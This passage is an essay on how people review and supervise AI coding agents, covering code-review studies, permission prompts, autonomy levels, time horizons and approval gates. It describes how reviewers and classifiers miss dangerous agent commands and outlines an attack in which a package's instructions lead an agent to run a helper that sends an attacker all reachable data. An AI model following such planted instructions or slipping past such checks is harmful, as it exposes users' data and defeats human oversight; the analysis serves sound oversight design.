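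Part of the exchange between author and reviewer is disappearing. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 percent agreed that reviews now felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19 percent disagreed. One reviewer felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs" because the author handed every comment to an agent. About half said that authors were unable to explain a change more often than before, twice as many as said the opposite. But respondents reported no clear change in how useful they found reviews for keeping up with the code.

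Losing understanding of the code can make later changes harder. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment in which people completed a first task better with coding agents but understood the code less well. When they then had to extend the code without an agent, they lost most of their advantage.

Review also makes someone responsible for the change. Farrag and Saber compared the documentation of four coding tools with the contracts that govern them. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, while its documentation describes the product doing this evaluation itself and recording the result as an approval. Even when a person clicks to approve, the record shows only that they approved, not whether they read the diff. Farrag and Saber found no mention in any of the documentation of a record showing that the user had carried out the check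 the terms require.

### Twice the load per reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests that 802 developers submitted between January 2024 and April 2026.

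The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then the total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median size of a change had also risen from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
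| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Only approval without comment from people | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Pull requests that did get a written human comment took longer. Before the rise, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge or closure. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank again only because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

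Despite all this, the revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If the thinner reviews had let through a lot of seriously faulty code, we would have expected more reverts, so He and colleagues reasonably take the lack of a rise as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Changes can do a good deal of damage without raising the revert rate. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a fault and undoing the whole change is the easiest remedy. If a user complained that a deleted bookmark was still on a tag page, the team would add the missing condition and keep the rest of the feature, which counts as a bug fix rather than a revert. Code that works but is hard to change doesn't lead to a revert either, nor does a feature that nobody on the team understands.

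The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that developers' use of AI by April 2026 was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts per developer. At those ratios, a developer who used to submit 1,000 pull requests, 10 of them reverts, would now submit 1,800, including 14 reverts. The rate would drop from 1.0 to about 0.8 percent, even though four more changes had problems serious enough to be reverted.

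He and colleagues also looked for ordinary fixes. In the two weeks after their AI-written change merged, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files, and the comparison excluded fixes by the developers' colleagues. *Who Finishes the Job?*, however, found that in open-source projects, agents' changes needed later fixes more often than people's.

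The company also had unusually good conditions, with no limits on AI spending and many new repositories. Reviewing changes may have been easier there than at a company with the same growth but older code.

### Habituation or justified trust

Reviewers may also change their habits as they see more code from agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests in public repositories during the first seven months of 2025. Together they had submitted 11,429 reviews. The researchers sorted these by how much experience the reviewer had at the time and compared the first tenth with the last:

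| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained comments without a decision, so a low approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code. The table also gives more weight to people who reviewed a lot. When every reviewer counts equally, the approval rate rose by about six percentage points between the first and second half of their reviews. Roughly half of the reviewers approved more often in the second half, and 28 percent approved less often.

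Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people stop looking closely after many harmless changes. That would fit the behavior of the testers in Anthropic's study, who refused fewer dangerous commands after many permission prompts. Yu and colleagues note that the reviewers who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more changes but inspected the code just as thoroughly.

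Comments don't measure how carefully reviewers inspect code. Reviewers mostly comment when they want something changed, so if the code improves, they will approve more of it and comment less, even if they read it just as carefully. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure whether their code improved.

Its other comparisons don't show whether the agents improved or reviewers became careless. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over these months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient towards everyone, but this is consistent with both explanations. Pull request size hardly changed, but size is a poor guide to quality. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the queue was longer, though nobody recorded how long people spent reading.

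In a September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang looked for signs of carelessness in 10,104 comments from the same reviews. They measured the variety of the vocabulary, the predictability of the word choice, the number of references to specific code and the share of comments that asked for something. None of the four declined significantly with experience, and the average comment length stayed between 16 and 20 words. Individual reviewers changed their style, but in different directions.

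The reviewers therefore wrote fewer comments, but the comments were no less substantive. This makes it less likely that they were commenting without paying attention. It doesn't show whether they read the changes they left no comments on, since a reviewer who had stopped reading would also leave none. As with the rejection rates for plans, distinguishing habituation from justified trust would require planting faults or tracking later outcomes.

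### Review rates in AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined merged pull requests in more than 2,000 public repositories of projects that build AI software. It compared the first quarter of 2024 with three quarters up to June 2026. In the later quarters, a person other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as in 2024. For pull requests with traces of AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

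That gap disappears when the researchers weight the data by contributor instead of by pull request. A few very active contributors can cause this. Suppose nine developers each submit 10 AI-written changes, of which colleagues review 80 percent, and a tenth developer submits 110, of which colleagues review 40 percent. Colleagues then review 58 percent of all the changes, but the average of the ten developers' rates is 76 percent. A low overall rate may therefore reflect how teams treat their busiest contributors, whether or not those contributors use AI. The researchers could also detect AI only where it left traces, so some of the supposedly human changes were probably AI-written too, which would make any real gap look smaller.

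They had already set aside the 42 most extreme accounts, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of these accounts' changes, or about 40 percent counting only repositories that were active throughout. In early 2024, the reviewed share was about 50 percent. These accounts were selected by volume alone, which doesn't establish that agents wrote the code, but high volume overloads reviewers either way.

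Human comments per 1,000 changed lines fell to 36 percent of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46 percent on others. This could have happened without people writing fewer comments, because the amount of code from a typical regular contributor nearly tripled. If the number of comments had stayed the same, that increase alone would have cut the rate to about a third.

Agents now review many of the pull requests that agents write. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at agents' pull requests in popular repositories, counting only those with at least one review. Agents alone reviewed 59 percent of them, people alone 10 percent, and both 31 percent. Maintainers may also have read some pull requests without leaving a comment.

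### Should agents replace human reviewers?

According to Newman and colleagues, the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while guidelines from the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request.

In June 2026, Monperrus argued for ending compulsory human review of most changes. Developers spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and a pull request often waits more than a day for a response. In his view, as agents write code faster, the queue grows and tired reviewers approve whatever looks plausible, so review delays the team without really checking the code. Agents can look for defects, enforce conventions and explain changes to the team at any hour. People would still decide about high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable.

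His argument about capacity is the best supported. At the company studied by He and colleagues, reviewers couldn't keep up, and delays fell when changes no longer had to wait for them. Adding automated reviewers while people still have to approve everything seems to help less. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for reviews reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, probably because overloaded developers are more likely to use it. Still, most users said it made their reviews faster and better.

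The claim that human approval has become a formality is harder to establish. Silent approvals are common, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has no need to write anything. People still find faults that agents miss. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, the best agent alone found 71.9 percent of the bugs in the public projects, and people and the agent together would have found 82.1 percent. The benchmark can't be used to rank people against agents, because half of its bugs were, by design, ones that people had missed. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and agents were better at spotting severe bugs. Many of these human reviews date from before coding agents, when reviewers had less to read.

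The agents did considerably worse in private company code. Only 23 percent of the bugs in that code were visible in the diff, compared with 46 percent in the public projects. Finding the rest required knowing the project, checking other files or running the program.

The most serious difficulty with Monperrus's proposal is recognising which changes need human review. He would keep review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given. But the bookmark feature looks like routine work, and an agent that doesn't know about the 30-day promise has no reason to ask for review. A colleague who handles customers' complaints might think of the promise within seconds.

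The colleague might be busy or new, or might approve the change without thinking about data retention. Compulsory approval ensures only that a person had the opportunity to object. Monperrus is right that this opportunity does very little good if nobody uses it, and a team that approves half of all its pull requests without comment could probably drop some of those approvals without noticing a difference. But his further claim, that an agent's approval is sufficient for the vast majority of changes, goes beyond the evidence, because none of these studies randomly assigned changes to human or automated review and then counted the faults that reached users.

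His answer on shared knowledge is also weak. An agent can write an excellent explanation of every change, but the team learns from it only if people read it, and they already have too little time to read. He acknowledges that informal exchange would suffer and recommends pair programming and mentoring instead.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand finished work. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, releases that depend on the work would stop until somebody understood it. The proposal is meant for companies that develop advanced AI and has not yet been tried. One advantage is that only a sample of projects needs to be audited. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one of them. An audit would check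 whether anyone understands the code, but it wouldn't replace the search for faults in each change.

### Faults found after the merge

Many faults get past every reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* collected bugs from the history of public projects, and about half of them had been discovered only after the merge. Teams limit the damage from such faults in three main ways.

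In a staged release, a small share of users, perhaps 1 percent, gets the new version first, and the team widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Monitoring means recording how the running program behaves, such as how many requests fail and how long pages take to load. In a rollback, the team restores the previous version.

Together these work well for faults that appear quickly and are easy to detect. If the Restore button sends its request to an address that doesn't exist, the number of failed requests rises within minutes. The team rolls back the change, and 99 percent of users never see the problem.

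Showing a deleted bookmark on a tag page causes no error, so the team would probably learn of it from a user. The faulty `erase_expired()` is worse because it can destroy an old bookmark on the day its user deletes it. The erasure itself succeeds, so monitoring would reveal the fault only if someone had thought to record how soon after deletion bookmarks disappear for good. A staged release limits the loss to the first group of users if the team waits long enough before widening it. But the broken promise about the 30 days can't show up until at least 30 days after the release, when everyone probably has the new version.

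Rolling back this feature would also make every bookmark that users had deleted under the new version reappear on the front page, because the old code ignores the `deleted_at` column. A careful team would plan for this before the release, for instance by adding a setting that switches off the new screen and buttons but keeps the filters. If colleagues have merged 30 other changes since, going back to the earlier version removes those too, unless the team can withdraw the bookmark change separately.

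Only a backup can restore the bookmarks that `erase_expired()` deleted, and some effects are outside the system. A team can change a password that a faulty release exposed, but it can't recall an email or retrieve private bookmarks that a stranger has copied.

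## How much an agent should do without asking

The bookmark owner could approve every edit, approve only the plan, or request the feature in the evening and read the pull request the next morning. All three arrangements could use the same model and tools, but they differ in the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may do before a person has to act.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a decision that developers make separately from capability. An agent that does well on every benchmark still has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. An agent that can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it does sums all day unsupervised, though it can't do much damage. The owner can therefore make an agent safer by having it ask more often, or by taking away its password to the live database.

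### Five roles for the user

Graded scales of automation are much older than coding agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. For AI agents it adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, which describes each level by the role left to the user:

| Level | Role | What the user does |
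|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its part |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the log and switch the agent off, but can't give instructions |

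The owner could build recoverable delete in at least three of these roles. As an operator, the owner opens `store.py`, decides that deleted bookmarks need a date, and has the agent complete the functions. As a consultant, the owner asks for a plan, objects to keeping deleted bookmarks indefinitely, and later answers the agent's question about repeated addresses. As an approver, the owner sends the request and does something else. The agent shows its plan without waiting for a reply, decides how to handle repeated addresses, and interrupts the owner only when it needs access to the live database.

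Level 4 is for agents that rarely ask, so its name for the user, "approver", is a little misleading. A developer who answers a permission prompt for every edit also approves things all day, but that agent has little autonomy because it can't make an edit without permission.

The level is also a poor guide to risk if users give consent too easily. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that needs the user's approval to earn money carries similar risks to one that can earn it by itself, if a simple approval is enough. When a user accepts every prompt without reading it, the agent is close to level 5, although it still stops to ask.

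An agent's level of autonomy can change during a task. The owner might be a consultant on the plan, an approver during the edits and an operator when the migration runs. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) offers a scale for software work, from AL0 to AL4, that grades how people and AI divide authority.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding out how much help an agent needs by first running it on sample tasks with no user involvement. If its success rate falls below a chosen threshold, the user takes a larger role in each new round until the agent reaches it. A team could use tasks it has already finished. It would have to repeat the test after changing the model or tools, since an agent that gains a database tool, for example, faces situations that the earlier rounds didn't cover.

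### What users allow in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Anthropic published the paper in February, when the default was still to approve each action by hand, so part of the rise comes from people changing a setting they disliked.

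More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn here is everything the agent does between starting work and stopping, not a single pass through the loop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

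The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude sorted the reasons, and these were the most common:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply missing technical context | 32% |
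| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of checking each action beforehand. The company's internal figures are compatible with this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models and the product also improved in those months, which could account for both changes.

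There are several reasons to doubt that supervision improved. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse the prompt, while a user without prompts has to interrupt, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Only about a third of interruptions supplied a correction or missing context, and stopping a dangerous action was not a common reason. Felder and colleagues, reviewing earlier interviews, report that experienced developers rarely monitored agents in real time. The experienced users in Anthropic's data were also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start. The study covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day.

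People appear to supervise agents less on harder work. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, people were involved in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

The study doesn't count the harmful actions that users stopped or missed, so it can't show whether interruptions can safely replace approvals. That depends largely on what the agent is doing. Relying on interruptions is reasonable if the agent starts rewriting the wrong file, because a user who notices after a minute can stop it and restore the old version. But if the agent empties the live bookmarks table, the command may finish before even a user who is watching closely can interrupt it, so giving up approval there means losing control.

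### When one approval pays

A simple rule helps to decide whether a particular approval is worth the trouble:

```
An approval pays if   p × d × L > c

p = chance that the action would do harm
d = chance that the reviewer catches it
L = loss if nobody does
c = cost of the review
```

Suppose that one action in 1,000 would cause a loss of $5,000. A reviewer whose time costs $100 an hour spends ten seconds on each prompt, so c is about $0.28. These values are invented, but Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supplies real ones for d:

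| Reviewer | d | p × d × L | More than $0.28? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 17% | $0.85 | Yes |
| Testers overall | 13.6% | $0.68 | Yes |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $0.25 | No |
| Testers added to the classifier | 0.6% | $0.03 | No |

The break-even catch rate is 5.6 percent. The same prompt can therefore be worth answering in the morning but not in the afternoon, when the reviewer has seen too many others. The last row counts only the dangerous commands that people caught and the automatic check missed, which were six of the 1,053.

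If repetition is what lowers the catch rate, each prompt makes the reviewer worse at answering later ones, and c does not include that cost. Removing 50 harmless prompts could raise the catch rate d for the remaining ones from 5 to 17 percent. With the values above, that would make each remaining prompt worth $0.60 more.

The size of the possible loss usually matters more than the reviewer's catch rate. If a bad edit in the project folder costs $20 to fix, reviewing each edit saves about a quarter of a cent on average, even with a catch rate of 13.6 percent. But if a command on the live database has a 1 percent chance of causing a $200,000 loss, a reviewer who catches only 5 percent of such mistakes saves $100 on average, and five minutes of careful reading costs about $8.

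The rule also applies to plans. Developers in the Waypoint study spent about eight minutes reviewing and revising an ordinary plan, which costs $14 at the same wage. If a faulty plan leads to two hours of rework, costing $200, the review saves money once p × d exceeds 7 percent. If one plan in five has a serious fault, developers would have to catch about a third of those faults for the review to break even.

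These sums treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000 as a steady expense of $5, which is fine for a company that takes such risks every day and can absorb an occasional loss. But a small company that loses the only copy of its customers' bookmarks may go out of business, whatever it saved on the other 999 actions. For irreversible losses of that size, the owner may reasonably require approval even when it fails the test.

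Responsibility doesn't fit into the formula either. A developer who turns off a prompt saves ten seconds, but it is the users who risk losing their bookmarks. Some decisions also need a named person who will answer for them, regardless of how often that person catches mistakes. But a company that makes someone approve 200 commands a day can blame that person for a mistake they had very little chance of seeing.

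These numbers are hard to get. A team rarely knows p for its own agent, and an attacker can raise it at any time. Reviewers sometimes refuse good actions, which creates more work. Approval takes ten seconds only if someone is there to answer, and an agent that asks at midnight may wait until nine in the morning.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

Besides approving actions, another concern is how large a task an agent can take on before someone should look at the result. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November.

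This means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, not that an agent can work unsupervised for that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures task difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people who set the times were new to each task, so a programmer who knows the code would need less time.

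Few owners would hand over a job with even odds of failure. To estimate how long a task can be at higher success rates, one has to assume something about how failures arise. The simplest assumption is a constant failure rate, under which each additional hour of human work brings the same risk:

```
success = 2^(−t / 27)             t = hours a person would need

80% success:  t = 27 × log2(1 / 0.80) = 8.7 hours
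99% success:  t = 27 × log2(1 / 0.99) = 0.39 hours, or 23 minutes
```

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, models a long task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt. If the risk per step stays the same, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the time horizon is the half-life. Ord proposed this model after finding that it fitted METR's earlier data well.

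In February 2026 Ord gave up the idea that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. A new analysis had fitted a curve with one more parameter, k, which allows the rate to change as the task goes on. A k of 1 means a constant rate. For every model, k was significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, so the risk of failure declines with time. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord points out that this makes success rates higher on long tasks and lower on short ones than the constant-rate model predicts. If the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is held fixed, more of the failures must come early.

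The formula becomes `success = 2^(−(t / 27)^k)`, and the estimates for short tasks shrink a lot:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Declining rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

We can test this against METR's results for GPT-5, an older model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gives its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Starting from the 50 percent horizon, a constant rate predicts 44 minutes at 80 percent, while k = 0.6 predicts 21, which is much closer to the measured value. So 8.7 hours is probably too optimistic, and four or five hours would be a better guess if current models follow the same pattern.

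Neither figure for the 99 percent horizon is reliable. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k, and in Ord's comparison it puts the 99 percent horizon 20 times higher. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more very short tasks to estimate them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increased as the time a person would need rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. A five-minute job may be almost as risky as a 25-minute one, so a rule like "no supervision below 20 minutes" would have little basis.

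The 27-hour figure is also uncertain. In the older set of tasks, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. The trend is much more certain, since the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

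Real work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The bookmark feature is messier than METR's tasks because a program can't score it against an unwritten promise about 30 days.

An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks of the same length. When GPT-5 attempted tasks close to its time horizon, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails. A team will learn more from recording which kinds of work its agent gets right than from knowing its time horizon.

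### Fewer prompts, firm gates or isolation

The case for fewer prompts rests partly on the low catch rates and partly on what people do when prompts annoy them. By mid-2026, 62 percent of Claude Code's users had either used the mode without checks or told the harness not to ask again about a shell command. Anthropic says the company Gusto adopted the classifier because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. For many users, then, the alternative to a classifier is no check at all. Anthropic also opposes rules requiring people to approve every action, and would rather focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

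Fewer interruptions should also mean more work gets done. Among business customers that adopted automatic checking, developers who use it submit about 25 percent more pull requests. Those developers may already have been the busiest, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer.

The case for firm human gates, points that the agent can't pass until a person acts, is compatible with all the evidence about permission prompts. A gate before the merge and another before any change to live data would come up far less often than those prompts. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls from other companies' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task with 100 calls would produce about one question. The strongest argument for gates is that a person may know something that neither the agent nor the classifier does, such as the 30-day promise.

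An approval gate works only if the harness can identify consequential actions, and Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also warn that people can make the result worse when the material is too complex for them. He, Demartini and Gadiraju saw something similar when participants edited correct plans and made them worse. It is not known how often people catch mistakes when approval gates are rare and well explained.

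Isolation limits the damage from harmful actions that classifiers and reviewers fail to catch. Willison describes an attack that might get past both. A software package comes with instructions to download some model files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper program sends an attacker all the data it can reach. A tired developer would approve the command because it looks routine, and Willison doesn't see how a classifier could recognise the attack. If the agent's machine holds no passwords or private data, the attacker can steal little.

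An agent isolated in a sandbox can't do work that needs real access, and someone has to set up test data that resemble the live data. Isolation also doesn't prevent or catch faults in the code itself. For example, a faulty `erase_expired()` does no harm in the sandbox, passes its test and is released when the change is merged.

A team can combine automatic checking, a firm gate and isolation, and they usually conflict only when an agent needs live access and nobody is there to approve it. Suppose that at two in the morning, an agent's new column works on the test copy, but the live table may have a different structure. With automatic checking, the classifier might allow a command that only reads the live table, so the work can continue. With a firm gate, the agent waits for the owner. With isolation, the agent has no password for the live database, so it records the question and leaves the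 migration unfinished. Whether a delay of a few hours is acceptable depends on how urgent the feature is and what else the password would let the agent do.

### Matching approvals to three tasks

The approvals a task needs depend mostly on how clear the goal is, whether people can undo the result, how far its effects reach, and how good the checks are. The severity scale in Anthropic's review of flagged sessions combines reversibility and reach. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

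The table compares a small fix to the front page, the complete bookmark feature, and the migration of the live database.

| | Front page shows the oldest bookmarks first | Recoverable delete | Adding `deleted_at` to the live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Clear | Mostly clear, but the 30-day promise is missing | Clear |
| Undoing it | Discard the edit | Easy before deployment, hard afterwards | May need a backup, which lacks the newest bookmarks |
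| Reach | One page | Every view of bookmarks | Every user at once |
| Checks | A test that fails on the old code | Tests and criterion C1, but nothing for unstated requirements | A rehearsal on a copy |
| Approval of the plan | None | Yes, by someone who knows the promises to users | Yes, of the script itself |
| Approval of single actions | None inside the sandbox | None inside the sandbox, but the agent asks when an approved assumption fails | Yes, or a person runs the command |
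| Review of the result | Automatic, with people checking a sample | A person compares the diff with the plan and opens every view | A person checks the live data |

For the small fix, a plan would take longer to read than the diff. If the job takes a person 15 minutes, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail between 0.6 and 4 percent of the time, according to the two failure models. The test should catch most of those failures, and the rest would take another edit to fix. Leaving such changes to automatic review also gives colleagues, who may already have twice as many pull requests as before, more time for those that need human review.

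An agent shouldn't make every small change without asking. If bookmarks are sorted in `find_bookmarks()`, a one-line edit to the sorting also affects the search page and possibly other programs, so someone should review it, or the agent should run tests on everything that calls the function. A vague request such as "Make the front page more useful" may also lead to a small, reversible edit, but tests can't check whether it is what the owner wanted. The agent should ask first, or produce two versions and let the owner choose.

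The complete feature might take a person eight hours. For a task that long, the same models predict a success rate of 72 to 81 percent, assuming a clean task with nothing left unstated. Reading the plan takes a few minutes and can prevent hours of work in the wrong direction. After that, the agent can edit freely, since the owner can still discard all the changes. Asking permission for each of its 200 edits and test runs would only tire out the person who has to review the result.

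The owner should supervise the agent more closely when the checks on its work are weaker. In an old application without tests, the agent could stop after the database work and again after the search, so that someone can try each part before the next one builds on it. If the company already has a test that deletes a bookmark and loads every page, and another that checks for data older than 30 days, human reviewers can concentrate on the design.

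The live migration would take a programmer perhaps a minute to run. That makes it the easiest of the three tasks by time horizon, and the agent would almost certainly get it right. It still needs the strictest approval, because the time horizon measures the chance of success and doesn't account for how much damage a failure would do. The agent can rehearse the script on a recent copy of the database and report how many rows changed, but a person should run it on the live database.

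A script that only adds an empty column is fairly easy to reverse, and a company that runs ten of them a week might let ordinary software apply them after a successful test run. If the script also erases old rows, a rollback can't restore them, so the owner should review a list of those rows before anyone runs it.
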